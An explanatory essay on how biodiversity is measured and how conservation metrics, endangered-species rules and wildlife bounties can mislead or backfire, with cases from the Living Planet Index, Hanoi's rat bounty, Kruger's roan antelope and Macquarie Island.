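*Assemblage Time Series Reveal Biodiversity Change but Not Systematic Loss* (Dornelas et al., 2014) analysed 100 long-term surveys covering more than 35,000 species. Species richness tended to rise in 59 surveys and fall in 41, but most trends were close to zero, with no consistent loss overall.

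The species themselves were changing, a process ecologists call turnover. In 79 of the 100 surveys, the mix of species grew less similar to the one first recorded. On average, about 10 percent of the species changed per decade, far more than in simulations of random arrivals and extinctions.

These results are compatible with a global extinction crisis. If ten islands each lose 5 bird species found nowhere else and gain the same 8 common ones, every island's count rises by 3 while the world loses 50 species. Valdez and colleagues (2023), in *The undetectability of global biodiversity trends using local species richness*, argue that local counts cannot reveal the global trend. Most of the surveys Dornelas and colleagues used also cover only the past 40 years, so they miss earlier losses.

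Timing can make a species count misleading even at a single site. Hillebrand, Blasius and colleagues (2018), in *Biodiversity change is uncoupled from species richness trends*, point out that a new species raises the count as soon as someone records one individual. A declining native species stays in the count until its last individual is gone, which may take decades. Damage to a habitat can therefore raise its species count at first, and a manager judged after five years might get credit for the increase.

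Hillebrand and colleagues propose measuring the exchange of species instead. For the island, the calculation is

(8 species gained + 5 lost) ÷ 28 species recorded in either survey ≈ 0.46

A ratio of 0 means the list of species has not changed, and 1 means none of the original species remain. In the three monitoring datasets, nearly all the species changed over time, with no matching trend in richness.

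But the ratio does not show whether a change was good or bad. If the 5 lost birds had survived in captivity, and conservationists reintroduced them and removed the 8 newcomers, the ratio would again be 0.46.

### How the Living Planet Index is averaged

The Living Planet Index tracks the size of animal populations rather than the number of species. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) gives an average decline of 73 percent between 1970 and 2022 in monitored populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians.

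Of the 35,803 populations in the index, 50 percent declined, 43 percent grew and 7 percent were stable (Ritchie, 2026, *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*). The average decline of 73 percent does not mean that 73 percent of wild animals have gone or that 73 percent of populations are shrinking.

Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, examined the computer code behind the index. Leaving aside the smoothing of the data, it works like this:

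1. For each population, divide its size in one year by its size the year before.
2. Average these ratios across the populations of each species in a region, and then across the species in each group, such as birds.
3. Average the groups within each region and then the regions, giving more weight to those with more species.
4. Average the results for land, fresh water and sea equally.
5. Multiply the previous year's index by the result, starting from 1 in 1970.

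Each average is a geometric mean, which multiplies the ratios together and takes a root, so a population that doubles cancels out one that halves. That is reasonable because populations grow and shrink by multiplication, but it also gives steep declines a lot of influence. If one population falls from 100 animals to 1 while 48 others each grow from 100 to 110, the average hardly moves, although the total number of animals rises by nearly 8 percent.

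Toszogyova and colleagues cite a finding that removing the populations with the steepest declines, less than 3 percent of the total, changes the global average from a fall to a rise. The test is one-sided because it removes only the worst cases. It shows that the average depends on a small number of severe declines, which may be real.

The step-by-step averaging can give a single population even more influence. Between 1974 and 1977, the only data for reptiles and amphibians on land in the Palearctic (Europe, North Africa and northern Asia) came from one declining population of vipers. The region's index ended 17 percent below its 1970 level with those four records included, and 72 percent above it without them. The early decline has a lasting effect because each year's index is the previous year's multiplied by that year's change.

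The effect on the index for all land was much smaller, about 3 percentage points. The database now marks that viper population as excluded from the global index, but in some cases one population still represents a whole group.

The ratios also do not work when a population reaches zero. The method therefore adds 1 percent of a population's average size to all its values, so dying out counts as roughly a hundredfold fall. Adding 0.1 percent instead would make it a thousandfold fall. When Toszogyova and colleagues removed the zeros, the final index rose from 32.7 to 51.9 percent of its 1970 level. But removing them also excludes some real local extinctions, which they recommend analysing separately.

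The weighting matters just as much. *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017) found that the index fell 58 percent between 1970 and 2012 when weighted by the number of species, and 20 percent without those weights. The weights correct for the large number of surveys in places with relatively few species. But *Past, present, and future of the Living Planet Index* acknowledges that they can also place the most weight where data are scarcest.

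Toszogyova and colleagues conclude that the index exaggerates the decline in the populations it covers. But they do not conclude that wildlife is doing well, because many populations may have disappeared with their habitat before anyone surveyed them. The evidence that some populations have collapsed is therefore good, but the 73 percent figure is much less certain.

The index is also unsuitable for judging recent policy. The reported decline went from 69 percent in the 2022 edition to 73 percent in the 2024 edition almost entirely because researchers had added data and changed which populations they included, not because of recent losses. For example, the 2022 edition counted non-native species, but later editions have not. None of these problems came from anyone trying to meet a target.

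### Has anyone gamed the Red List Index?

The Red List Index measures extinction risk. The IUCN classes each species it assesses in a category, and the index gives each category a score: 0 for least concern, 1 for near threatened, 2 for vulnerable, 3 for endangered, 4 for critically endangered and 5 for extinct. The formula is

index = 1 − (sum of all scores ÷ (5 × number of species))

An index of 1 means that every species is of least concern, and 0 means that all are extinct.

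This index moves in the right direction for the island. If the 5 lost birds were critically endangered, each one's score rises from 4 to 5, and the common newcomers cannot offset that. But the world has about 11,000 bird species, so the global index for birds falls by only 0.00009.

Most species that change Red List category do so because of better knowledge or revised taxonomy, according to SPREP's *Red List Index (RLI)*. To avoid false trends, the index includes only changes that assessors judge to be genuine, so it depends heavily on their judgement.

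In 2011 Newton argued that making the index a policy target could change both where conservation effort goes and how experts assess species. Because the formula counts every step between categories the same, an agency that wanted a better score could choose species that are cheap to move by one step over those most in need. Governments could also press assessors to choose a lower-risk category, or to treat a real decline as a correction of earlier data.

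There is little sign so far of large-scale manipulation. WWF's 2026 report lists the index among four measures that all show decline, which we would not expect if governments had been inflating it. But a falling index could still have influenced which species received money. Newton's warning is plausible, but it has not been established as a case of Goodhart's law.

It has also had only a weak test, because scientists outside government compile the global index. National reporting could provide a stronger one. The Kunming-Montreal framework made the Red List Index a headline indicator, and governments' first reports under it were due in February 2026. *Assessing coverage of the monitoring framework of the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* (Affinito, Butchart and colleagues, 2025) explains that international bodies fill in values for some indicators, but governments may replace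 these with their own. A national figure may be more accurate, but a government that supplies it is also helping to assess its own performance. Newton recommended safeguards against manipulation for such cases.

### What do governments have to report?

The framework has 4 goals and 23 targets. Affinito and colleagues, most of them members of the expert group that advised on the indicators, split these into 190 elements that can be measured separately, then checked how many the official indicators cover.

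| Indicators that governments report | Elements fully covered | Elements partly covered |
|---|---|---|
| Required indicators only | 19% | 40% |
| With recommended breakdowns, such as by species group | 22% | 41% |
| With all optional indicators as well | 29% | 47% |

Even if governments reported everything, 12 percent of the elements would have no indicator. Coverage is best for the goal of conserving species and ecosystems, where existing indicators cover at least 90 percent of the elements in part or in full. They cover none of the elements under the goal of sharing the benefits of genetic resources fairly.

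The numerical headline indicators fully cover only 11 percent of the elements. Much of the remaining required coverage comes from questionnaires about what governments have done, such as whether they have passed suitable laws. These help check whether a government has acted, but its answers could improve even if nature does not.

Even with perfect data, some indicators may be unsuitable for tracking local or short-term change. At a 2023 workshop, 78 scientists and practitioners assessed six of the framework's indicators, including the Living Planet Index and the Red List Index, assuming perfect data. They judged none of the six suitable for tracking change in a single park or municipality, according to Hébert, Jousse and colleagues, in *Biodiversity indicators miss local and short-term change*. They also had little confidence that the indicators could detect changes within six years. These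 findings are expert opinions, as the workshop did not test the indicators.

One of the six, the Species Protection Index, can respond quickly because it measures how well protected areas cover species' ranges. Like the percentage of land protected, it rises when a government creates a park, whether or not the animals there are recovering. A government that needs to show progress by 2030 therefore has a reason to favour measures of its own actions over measures of wildlife.

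### What do biodiversity credits count?

Biodiversity credits are units that a company or donor can buy to fund a benefit for nature. Some schemes count an area of habitat conserved for a set period, while others count a percentage improvement across several measures, such as habitat condition and species richness. Jetz, Balfour and colleagues describe the measurement standards for voluntary credits as variable in *Global biodiversity measurement to meet scale-dependent needs and opportunities*.

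A common unit is harder to design for biodiversity than for carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, but a hectare of forest with the last population of a frog can't be swapped for a hectare of ordinary woodland. If a scheme counts only local improvement, a 10 percent gain could earn the same credits in both places, and developers would tend to choose the cheaper site. Jetz and colleagues predict that credit prices will reflect both local benefits and a site's global importance.

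### Native, endemic and abundant species

Counting only native species would change the island's score from +3 to −5 and fix its most obvious error. But losing a native bird that is common elsewhere would count as much as losing an endemic one, which lives nowhere else.

Jetz and colleagues describe a measure that separates the two, called endemism richness or range rarity. For each species, it divides the suitable habitat in one place by the suitable habitat in the whole world. Each of the 5 endemic birds scores 1 on the island. If each newcomer has a thousand times as much habitat worldwide as on the island, it scores 0.001. The change is therefore

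(8 × 0.001) − (5 × 1) = −4.992

This is close to the loss the world suffers. But it requires good maps of where every species lives, and gaps in the maps can make the surveyed places look more important than they are. It also gives little weight to a common tree that feeds most of the animals in a forest.

Neither measure detects population declines. If each of the island's 15 surviving native bird species fell from 10,000 individuals to 100, the native count would still be 15. The Biodiversity Intactness Index is meant to capture such losses by estimating how much of an area's original wildlife remains. *Nine changes needed to deliver a radical transformation in biodiversity measurement* (Sutherland, Burgess and colleagues, 2026) gives a global average of about 77 percent, compared with a proposed critical threshold of about 90 percent. Researchers model the index largely from human pressures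 such as land use, so it could miss birds killed by rats in an otherwise untouched forest.

| Measure | Change on the island | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| All species | +3 | Which species they are |
| Native species | −5 | Abundance, and whether a species lives elsewhere |
| Range rarity | −4.992 | Abundance, and the local role of common species |
| Native abundance | Depends on how many birds die | Whether a species lives elsewhere |

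In *Global metrics for terrestrial biodiversity*, Burgess, Ali and colleagues reviewed 573 metrics, 283 of which describe the state of nature. Of those, 86 measure how intact an area is, 61 measure how important it is, and only 5 measure both. They recommend that governments and businesses use a small set of complementary metrics.

A set of indicators is harder to game than a single number, because if a manager raises one measure at the expense of another, the decline will show in the set. But every extra survey costs money. Jones, Collen and colleagues (2011) warn in *The why, what, and how of global biodiversity indicators* that monitoring could absorb a large share of conservation funds.

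A funder choosing between projects may still want to combine the measures into one score. Hatfield and Carroll (2022), in *Details in decline(s)?*, ask whether a 20 percent increase in giant pandas would offset a 20 percent decline in cheetahs. Simple averaging treats the two changes as roughly equal, but whether they are depends on what people value, and better data on the two species would not settle that.

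## When do wildlife laws and bounties backfire?

Some wildlife policies, unlike the Living Planet Index, give people a financial stake in individual animals. Under the US Endangered Species Act of 1973, a landowner can lose the right to sell timber if a rare bird settles in the wood. A bounty pays people to kill unwanted animals. Either policy can lead people to do the opposite of what the government intended.

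### The landowner's calculation

Section 9 of the Act makes it illegal to "take" an endangered animal, which includes harming it. For decades, federal regulations defined harm to include damaging habitat badly enough to kill or injure animals, and the Supreme Court upheld this definition in 1995. But the restriction applied only where a protected species lived, so the owner of suitable but unoccupied habitat could cut down every tree.

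The red-cockaded woodpecker of the southeastern United States usually nests in pines more than 70 years old and feeds in pines as young as 30. It can travel up to 15 miles to find new habitat or a mate. Lueck and Michael (2003) report in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* that keeping 200 acres of mature pine for a single colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber sales.

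Suppose a stand of pine is worth $100,000 and gains 6 percent in value each year, while the owner could sell it now and earn 4 percent on the money. Waiting a year yields $106,000 instead of $104,000, so the owner keeps the trees. Now suppose there is a 3 percent chance each year that woodpeckers will settle and make the timber unsaleable. The expected value of waiting falls to

0.97 × $106,000 = $102,820

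The owner now does better by cutting the trees at once, before any woodpecker arrives. The risk of one arriving rises as the trees age, so owners have a particular reason to cut stands that are about to become good habitat. Cutting for this reason is called pre-emptive habitat destruction.

### Did owners cut their forests early?

The best-known case involves Ben Cone, a North Carolina landowner whose 7,200 acres held 12 woodpecker colonies. The US Fish and Wildlife Service barred him from logging about 1,500 of those acres. He responded by clear-cutting potential habitat on the rest and shortening his harvest cycle from 80 years to 40.

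Lueck and Michael tested whether such behaviour was widespread. They used records of 1,199 private pine plots in North Carolina that surveyors visited in 1984 and 1990, and counted the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot. They estimated how the number of colonies affected the chance of harvest, allowing for the age, species and value of the trees, site quality and owner type.

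| Age of stand | Chance of harvest with no colonies within 15 miles | Chance of harvest with 171 colonies within 15 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 27.8% | 33.8% |
| 50 years | 44.1% | 50.9% |
| 70 years | 61.5% | 67.8% |

Most of the harvesting near woodpeckers would therefore have happened anyway. Owners in areas with many colonies also cut their trees about two to three years younger on average. Lueck and Michael think it is more likely that a few owners cut decades early than that everyone cut slightly early.

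Even a small change could matter to a rare bird. In the Sandhills, the part of the state with the most woodpeckers, Lueck and Michael estimate that early cutting removed enough habitat for 21 to 67 colonies. Private land there had only 84 colonies in the early 1980s. They assume that the felled stands were large enough for a colony and that woodpeckers would have found them.

The number of colonies within 5 miles had no statistically significant effect, although owners should worry most about the nearest birds. Lueck and Michael suggest that some of these plots may already have been under logging restrictions, which would hide the effect. Colonies were densest in five Sandhills counties, so other differences between those counties and the rest of the region could explain part of the result.

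Other research supports the basic finding. Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, found that owners close to known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut timber and to clear-cut it. Byl (2015), in *Toward More Effective Endangered Species Regulation*, estimated that owners in North Carolina were 25 percent more likely to harvest mature pines if woodpeckers were nearby.

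The effect may have faded in the 1990s. In a draft follow-up, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (2004), Lueck and Michael found little sign of early cutting in a survey of 530 owners covering 1993 to 1997. They suggest this could be because the survey data were less detailed, or because the government had relaxed its rules and owners had less to fear. Another possible reason is that the survey left out timber companies. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (1998), Michael had found that only industrial owners responded to the risk of regulation.

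### Pygmy owls and advance warning

The economists John List, Michael Margolis and Daniel Osgood studied land near Tucson, Arizona, where the government had proposed critical habitat for the cactus ferruginous pygmy owl. According to Adler's *Anti-Conservation Incentives*, they found that owners developed land designated as habitat an average of one year earlier than equivalent land elsewhere. Undeveloped land in the designated area also lost value relative to other land.

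A difference of one year does not show how much extra land the owners eventually developed, or whether the owls declined as a result. Adler, a law professor and critic of the Act, argues that faster development tends to mean more development, because someone might have protected the land if it had stayed undeveloped longer.

The government had published its proposed habitat map months before any restrictions took effect, which gave owners time to act. A similar map set off a rush to cut trees in Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, in 2006. Within eight months the city had issued 368 logging permits but few building permits. Wetland protections can prompt the same kind of rush. When North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland in a few months as they usually did in a year.

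### Does the Act help species overall?

The woodpecker studies do not establish that the Act's net effect on private land is negative, though Adler suggests it could be. The Act also stopped owners with resident woodpeckers from logging. Lueck and Michael could not estimate how much of that habitat would have disappeared without the Act, so they could not say whether woodpeckers on private land gained or lost overall.

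Managers of public land have much less incentive to cut early because they do not keep the profits from timber. About 79 percent of the woodpecker colonies counted in 1995 were on public land. In the Pacific Northwest, logging fell sharply after the northern spotted owl was protected. Harvests in federal forests dropped by 87 percent from 1988 into the 1990s, according to EPIC (2025), an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago. So the law changed how these forests were used, although the drop in logging does not prove that the owls recovered.

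The red-cockaded woodpecker is now listed as threatened, a less severe category than endangered (Daniel 2026, *Environmental groups sue government to stop a big change*). That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the Act contributed. Adler pointed out in 2008 that only a handful of listed species had recovered, but a law can save a species from extinction without making it common enough to leave the list.

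### Safe harbor agreements

In 1995 the Fish and Wildlife Service introduced safe harbor agreements in the North Carolina Sandhills. An owner agrees to protect the woodpeckers already on the land, and the government agrees not to impose further restrictions if more arrive. An owner who has two colonies when signing and later gains five more must keep enough habitat for two, but may eventually log the rest. An owner who starts with none has little reason to fear new arrivals.

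Byl (2019), in *Perverse Incentives and Safe Harbors in the Endangered Species Act*, compared harvests on individual properties and found that safe harbor participation was associated with a drop of 7 to 13 percentage points in harvesting. Participation is voluntary, so some landowners who joined may have been less inclined to cut anyway. Byl matched similar properties and compared them over time to reduce this problem.

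These agreements weaken the incentive but don't eliminate it, because owners who do not sign still face the old risk. Paying owners could persuade more of them to cooperate, but the payments may have to be large. In a computer-based experiment for his 2015 dissertation, Byl found that strong financial incentives worked best and weak ones were surprisingly ineffective.

### The 2026 change to the habitat rules

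The government has since removed much of the restriction. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) deleted the regulatory definition of "harm", effective 14 September 2026. The law firm Nossaman describes that definition as the main way the Act affected private activities (*Agencies Rescind Harm Definition*, 2026). Another law firm, Bracewell (2026), says that under the new interpretation, changing habitat alone no longer counts as illegal "take".

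The change may not last. Several groups have sued (Price, 2026, *Pushback Mounts Against Trump’s Attacks on the Endangered Species Act*), and the Justice Department was defending the rule in October (Fortozo, 2026, *DOJ defends rule rescinding ‘harm’ definition*).

If the rule survives, owners of empty habitat will have less reason to destroy it, but owners whose land already has endangered animals will be freer to log or build. The effect on a species depends on which group's land matters more to it, and Lueck and Michael could not determine this even for woodpeckers. Safe harbor agreements may also attract fewer owners, because the restriction they protect against has become much weaker.

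### Rat tails in Hanoi

A bounty pays people to kill an animal, usually requiring a body part as proof. In 1902, during a global plague pandemic, the French colonial government tried to rid Hanoi of rats. The historian Michael Vann reconstructed the campaign from archival records and discusses it in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, published in Made in China Journal.

At the height of Hanoi's 1902 campaign against rats, 20,112 were reported killed on 21 June alone, according to Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*. The government offered residents one cent per rat and accepted a tail as proof. Some people cut off the tails and released the rats, which could go on breeding. Others smuggled rats into the city or farmed them, and the government soon ended the bounty, according to Culture Trip's *The Story Behind Hanoi's Rat Massacre of 1902*.

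The surviving records are incomplete, so it is unclear how many tails came from such tricks, or whether the bounty left Hanoi with more rats than it would otherwise have had. The plague outbreak that killed at least 263 people there in 1906 is weak evidence about the bounty's effect because it came four years later.

In a more famous story, set in Delhi under British rule, the government paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the money, and they released the snakes when the payments stopped. This story gave the "cobra effect" its name, but it should not count as a documented case because the evidence for it is very thin. It usually circulates as an anecdote, without the kind of archival support that Vann provides for Hanoi.

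### The pig bounty at Fort Benning

A bounty can also fail without any cheating. Wild pigs at Fort Benning, a US Army base in Georgia, damaged rare plants, ate protected animals and disrupted training. In June 2007 the base began paying hunters $25 per tail, later raised to $40, hoping to eradicate the pigs. In *Effectiveness of a Bounty Program for Reducing Wild Pig Densities*, Ditchkoff, Holtfreter and Williams (2017) estimated pig numbers in two parts of the base from photographs taken every three minutes at baited sites.

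| | South area | North area |
|---|---|---|
| Bait, traps and night hunting | Allowed | Banned |
| Pigs killed during the surveys | 78 | 12 |
| Pigs per square kilometre, first survey | 1.52 | 1.58 |
| Pigs per square kilometre, last survey | 3.52 | 1.95 |

Hunters killed 1,138 pigs across the base by February 2008. The programme cost $57,296, including traps and bait, or about $50 per pig. But hunters had killed an average of 939 pigs a year before the bounty, so many of these kills would probably have happened without it.

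Participants had also spread 40 tons of corn and 30 tons of kitchen waste as bait, which may have helped the pigs to breed. A male's tail earned as much as a female's, so participants had no reason to concentrate on females, which matter most for population growth. In the south, 45 percent of the pigs killed were adult males, some probably chosen as trophies.

The bounty can't be blamed for all of the increase. A severe drought was ending, and the acorn crop was unusually large. The southern population had been larger in 2006, so part of its growth may have been a recovery. In the north, the margins of error for the first and last surveys overlap, so the small increase there could be due to chance. The study also had no similar base without a bounty for comparison. It is therefore good evidence that the bounty failed to reduce the pigs, but weaker evidence that it increased them.

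Trapping whole family groups of pigs, which avoids leaving the breeding females behind, worked better elsewhere. When Kilgo, Vukovich and colleagues tested this method, pig density fell by 53 percent in a year.

### The pikeminnow programme

The northern pikeminnow is a native fish that eats millions of young salmon and steelhead trout in the Columbia River basin each year. Since the early 1990s, the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal electricity agency, has funded a programme that pays anglers to catch it. The programme aims to remove 10 to 20 percent of the larger pikeminnows each year, not to eradicate the species.

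In the Columbia River pikeminnow reward fishery, anglers must register and then hand in their catch at staffed stations. Only fish at least 9 inches long qualify, according to Washington Department of Fish and Wildlife's *This year’s predatory pikeminnow reward fishery extended through Oct. 11* (2020). Most qualifying fish earn $6 to $10 each, and specially tagged ones earn $500. Anglers turned in 150,456 qualifying fish in 2025, and the top earner made $159,310, according to Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Annual Columbia River Pikeminnow Reward Fishery Opens May 1* (2026).

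The programme met its removal goal that year, according to draft estimates in FISHBIO's *A Solid Year for Columbia Snake Pikeminnow Program*. Oregon Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Northern Pikeminnow Sport Reward Program* says that pikeminnows now eat up to 40 percent fewer young salmon and steelhead than before the programme. That figure is a maximum, and it comes from an agency that helps manage the fishery. It does not show that 40 percent more salmon survive, because other predators may eat some of the spared fish.

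With so much money at stake, anglers have a reason to cheat, for example by handing in fish caught outside the eligible waters. According to the Northern Pikeminnow Sport-Reward Program's *Catch Cash*, the programme can void a payment voucher if an angler breaks the rules. Inspecting the fish is a better safeguard than counting tails, but it may not reveal where the angler caught them.

### When can a bounty work?

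A bounty shrinks a population only if hunters remove animals faster than they are replaced. If a population grows by half each year, from 1,000 to 1,500, hunters must kill 500, or a third of the animals, just to return it to its original size. Ditchkoff and colleagues note that rabbits and mice usually breed too quickly for bounties to control them. Animals can also move in from elsewhere. In the southern area at Fort Benning, hunters killed about as many pigs as the first survey had estimated were there, yet density more than doubled. Either the survey missed many pigs, or births and new arrivals quickly replaced those killed.

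Ditchkoff and colleagues report that bounties on coyotes and dingoes often failed because the payments were too low to make people hunt more, while higher payments have encouraged fraud and farming. A bounty therefore has to be worth more than the effort of catching a wild animal. Unless inspectors can tell wild animals from bred or imported ones, it also has to be less than the cost of breeding or importing one.

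Getting people to hunt animals for a bounty rather than farm them becomes harder as a programme succeeds. Suppose a bounty pays $10, and raising an animal in captivity costs $8. While the species is common, catching a wild one costs $4, so people hunt. Once it is rare, catching one costs $12, so only farming is profitable. Raising the bounty to $14 would make hunting profitable again, but it would also triple the farmers' profit from $2 to $6 per animal.

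The pikeminnow programme largely avoids this problem because it does not pay people to catch the last few fish. People are also unlikely to profit from raising a pikeminnow to 9 inches for a reward of $6 to $10, whereas rats are cheap to keep and breed within months. Ditchkoff and colleagues conclude that Fort Benning should have begun with a modest reduction in pigs and adjusted the payments as it learned what worked.

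## What happens when an ecosystem is managed for one species?

The pikeminnow programme suppresses one native fish to help salmon and steelhead. Many other conservation programmes focus on how a single kind of animal is doing, often for good reasons. People may value the animal for its own sake, or the law may protect it by name. Staff can count one species every year on a budget too small to survey everything. Managers may also hope it will act as an umbrella species, one whose protection also shelters many others in the same habitat.

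A manager who adds water, removes a predator or fells trees to help one animal species also changes conditions for every other species that drinks, feeds or nests there. Counting the favoured animal does not reveal these effects, which sometimes harm that animal too.

### Water holes and roan antelope in Kruger

In South Africa's Kruger National Park, managers built artificial water points to help wildlife, including the rare roan antelope, through dry periods. Zebra and wildebeest rely more on surface water than roan do, so the new water attracted large numbers of them into roan habitat. Between 1986 and 1993, the park's roan population fell from about 450 to 45.

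*Establishing the causes of the roan antelope decline* (Harrington et al., 1999) compares possible explanations using long-term counts, vegetation records and predator sightings.

| Possible cause | Conclusion of Harrington et al. |
|---|---|
| Anthrax, or stress from vaccination against it | Not supported by the evidence |
| Drought | Not enough alone, but may have contributed by damaging the grass |
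| Competition from zebra and wildebeest | Their grazing may have slowed the grass's recovery |
| Predation | Lions, which increased after the zebra and wildebeest arrived, seem to have caused the initial crash |

More adult roan died, while calf survival hardly changed. Hunger would normally have reduced calf survival too. Harrington et al. concluded that lions were the immediate cause of the decline and the water points the underlying one. *Viability of a diminishing roan antelope population* (2003) later used a computer simulation and also found that drought and poorer habitat alone could not explain the decline.

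Lions that live mainly on zebra can stay numerous and keep killing the last few roan, whereas lions that depended on roan would have declined as roan became scarce. If the lions kill 10 adult roan a year, that is about 2 percent of a population of 450, but 22 percent of a population of 45. Ecologists call this apparent competition, in which one prey species harms another by feeding their shared predator.

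Closing the water points did not clearly reverse the damage. Harrington et al. reported that roan herds near some closed water points were recovering. But *Towards an adaptive management approach for the conservation of rare antelope* (Grant and van der Walt, 2000) reported that the zebra had left and that rare antelope had not increased as expected in six years. With so few roan left, a few births could have looked like a recovery. The park's roan population later stabilized at about 50, according to SANBI, South Africa's national biodiversity institute.

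Kruger's water was meant for many species, but water provided for a single species can have a similar effect. *Year-round water management for desert bighorn sheep corresponds with visits by predators* linked the water to visits by predators rather than by sheep.

### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

Sealers brought cats and rabbits to Macquarie Island, between Australia and Antarctica, in the nineteenth century. The rabbits stripped the vegetation, so in 1978 managers introduced the Myxoma virus, which kills rabbits. The plants recovered, but the cats then turned to native seabirds, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Lessons learned from devastating effects of cat eradication on Macquarie Island*. Managers responded by killing all the cats, the last in 2000, and rabbit numbers then soared.

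The estimates below come from Terauds, Doube and colleagues (2014), in *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore*.

| Period | Cats | Myxoma virus | Estimated rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Present | Not yet established | 355,000 |
| Late 1980s to late 1990s | Present | Released regularly | 20,000–30,000 |
| 2005 | Gone | Only old stock left | 222,000 |

In *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009) blamed the removal of the cats for the increase and the island-wide damage to plants that followed.

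In *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, Dowding, Murphy and colleagues objected that the virus had begun to fail at almost the same time. Supplies became irregular in 1999, and the last batch, made in October 2000, expired in 2002. Two decades of regrowth had also given the rabbits plenty to eat. Cats had not prevented the rabbit peak in the 1970s, and 2,000 female rabbits could produce almost 40,000 young a year. Dowding and colleagues accepted that losing the cats might have contributed, but not that it was the sole cause.

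In their reply, *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, Bergstrom and colleagues argued that cats had eaten fewer rabbits in earlier decades because seabirds were more plentiful. They also ran new models that included the number of rabbits staff had shot with virus-soaked pellets each year. Using one set of population estimates, they attributed about 20,000 extra rabbits to the cats' removal and called the effect of the virus small. Using another, they attributed 40,000 extra rabbits to the removal, and the effect of the virus was not statistically significant.

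However, the "small" effect is that of a single pellet hit. In the first model, removing the cats raises the logarithm of rabbit numbers by 0.165, and each hit lowers it by 0.00034. Losing 485 hits a year would therefore raise rabbit numbers as much as removing the cats (0.165 ÷ 0.00034 ≈ 485). A loss of that size is plausible, because the scale on the reply's chart of yearly hits runs to 1,600. The models also cover only 16 years, which include no long period when the cats were gone and the virus was still fully effective. The cats' removal probably contributed to the boom, but these data cannot show by how much.

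In their 1996 plan for the cats, managers recognized that rabbits might increase and budgeted for more virus, but they did not know that virus production would stop. Removing the cats did help seabirds. Cats had been killing an estimated 60,000 of them a year, and by 2000 grey petrels were breeding on the island again after an absence of more than 80 years.

The Australian and Tasmanian governments then committed A$24.7 million to eradicating rabbits, rats and mice together. Bad weather stopped the first attempt in 2010, after helicopters had spread poison bait over about 8 percent of the island (Springer 2016, *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic*). Scavenging seabirds ate poisoned carcasses and died. Before trying again in 2011, the team released a different rabbit virus, which killed an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the rabbits, so far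 fewer were left to eat the bait and become poisonous carcasses. Searchers found 0.93 dead animals per baited hectare in 2010 and 0.11 in 2011, although they searched harder the second time.

Hunters with dogs killed the last few rabbits, and the island was officially free of rabbits, rats and mice in 2014. Its tall grasses have since regrown, and giant petrels and skuas, some of which were killed by the bait, are returning to their former numbers, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Macquarie Island’s astounding recovery, ten years on from rats, mice and rabbits*.

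Dowding and colleagues point out that nobody had a method for eradicating rabbits and rodents from such a large island when the cat programme began. The governments therefore could not have removed every pest at once, and if they had waited for a method, cats would have killed many more seabirds.

### Clearing trees for sage-grouse

The greater sage-grouse is a ground-nesting bird of the sagebrush plains in the western United States. Pinyon pines and junipers have spread across much of its habitat since the late nineteenth century, partly because people have put out the fires that used to kill young trees. Land managers now clear these conifers on a large scale.

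In *Better living through conifer removal*, Severson, Hagen and colleagues (2017) followed 219 female grouse and 225 nests in and around southern Oregon from 2010 to 2014. Crews cut trees on 6,488 hectares of one study area and left a second area as a control. By 2014, annual survival of females was 6.6 percent higher in the cleared area than in the control, and nest survival was 18.8 percent higher. When the researchers put these figures into a population simulation, the growth rate was 25 percent higher in the cleared area than in the control.

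The statistical support is weaker than those figures suggest. For nests, a model in which survival changed equally in both areas after 2012 fitted the data better than the model that produced the 18.8 percent figure. For females, a model with the same trend in both areas fitted almost as well as the best one. But the birds' movements also suggest a benefit. *Short term response of sage grouse nesting to conifer removal* (2017) reports that 29 percent of the marked grouse had shifted their nesting into cleared habitat within three years.

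The pinyon jay, by contrast, needs these conifers. It buries pine seeds for later, and the ones it forgets can grow into new trees. Its population has fallen by more than 80 percent in 50 years, according to KUNM (2026), a New Mexico radio station. *A hidden cost of single species management* (2023) used 13 years of bird counts to model where jays live. Jays were densest where sagebrush and conifers mix, and managers prefer to clear this kind of land for grouse. Clearing places with many jays would probably reduce their numbers.

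This is a prediction, and much of the clearing may have been outside jay habitat. *Regional Context for Balancing Sagebrush- and Woodland-Dependent Songbird Needs* (Tack, Smith and colleagues, 2023) compared bird maps with the locations of past tree cutting under the Sage Grouse Initiative, a federal programme. The cutting had largely avoided jay habitat and had probably helped two sagebrush songbirds, Brewer's sparrow and the sage thrasher.

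The most direct evidence of harm to jays comes from thinning in New Mexico. *Thinning effects and underlying pathways for birds of conservation concern* (Zhao, Darr and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to find a statistically significant negative effect on the species, according to Defenders of Wildlife, a campaign group that employs Darr and helped run the research. But the group says that thinning in the jay's range is commonly done to reduce fire risk and improve grazing, not to help grouse. *Pinyon-juniper specialist birds are resilient to local-scale reduction of canopy cover* (Jones, Merriell and colleagues, 2025) found that birds of these woodlands coped with a local loss of canopy, so the effect may depend on how much woodland is lost and where.

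Clearing for grouse is therefore a plausible threat to some jays, but nobody has shown that it caused their long decline. Defenders of Wildlife petitioned in 2022 for legal protection for the jay. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *National Domestic Listing Workplan* (2026) schedules a decision for fiscal year 2028.

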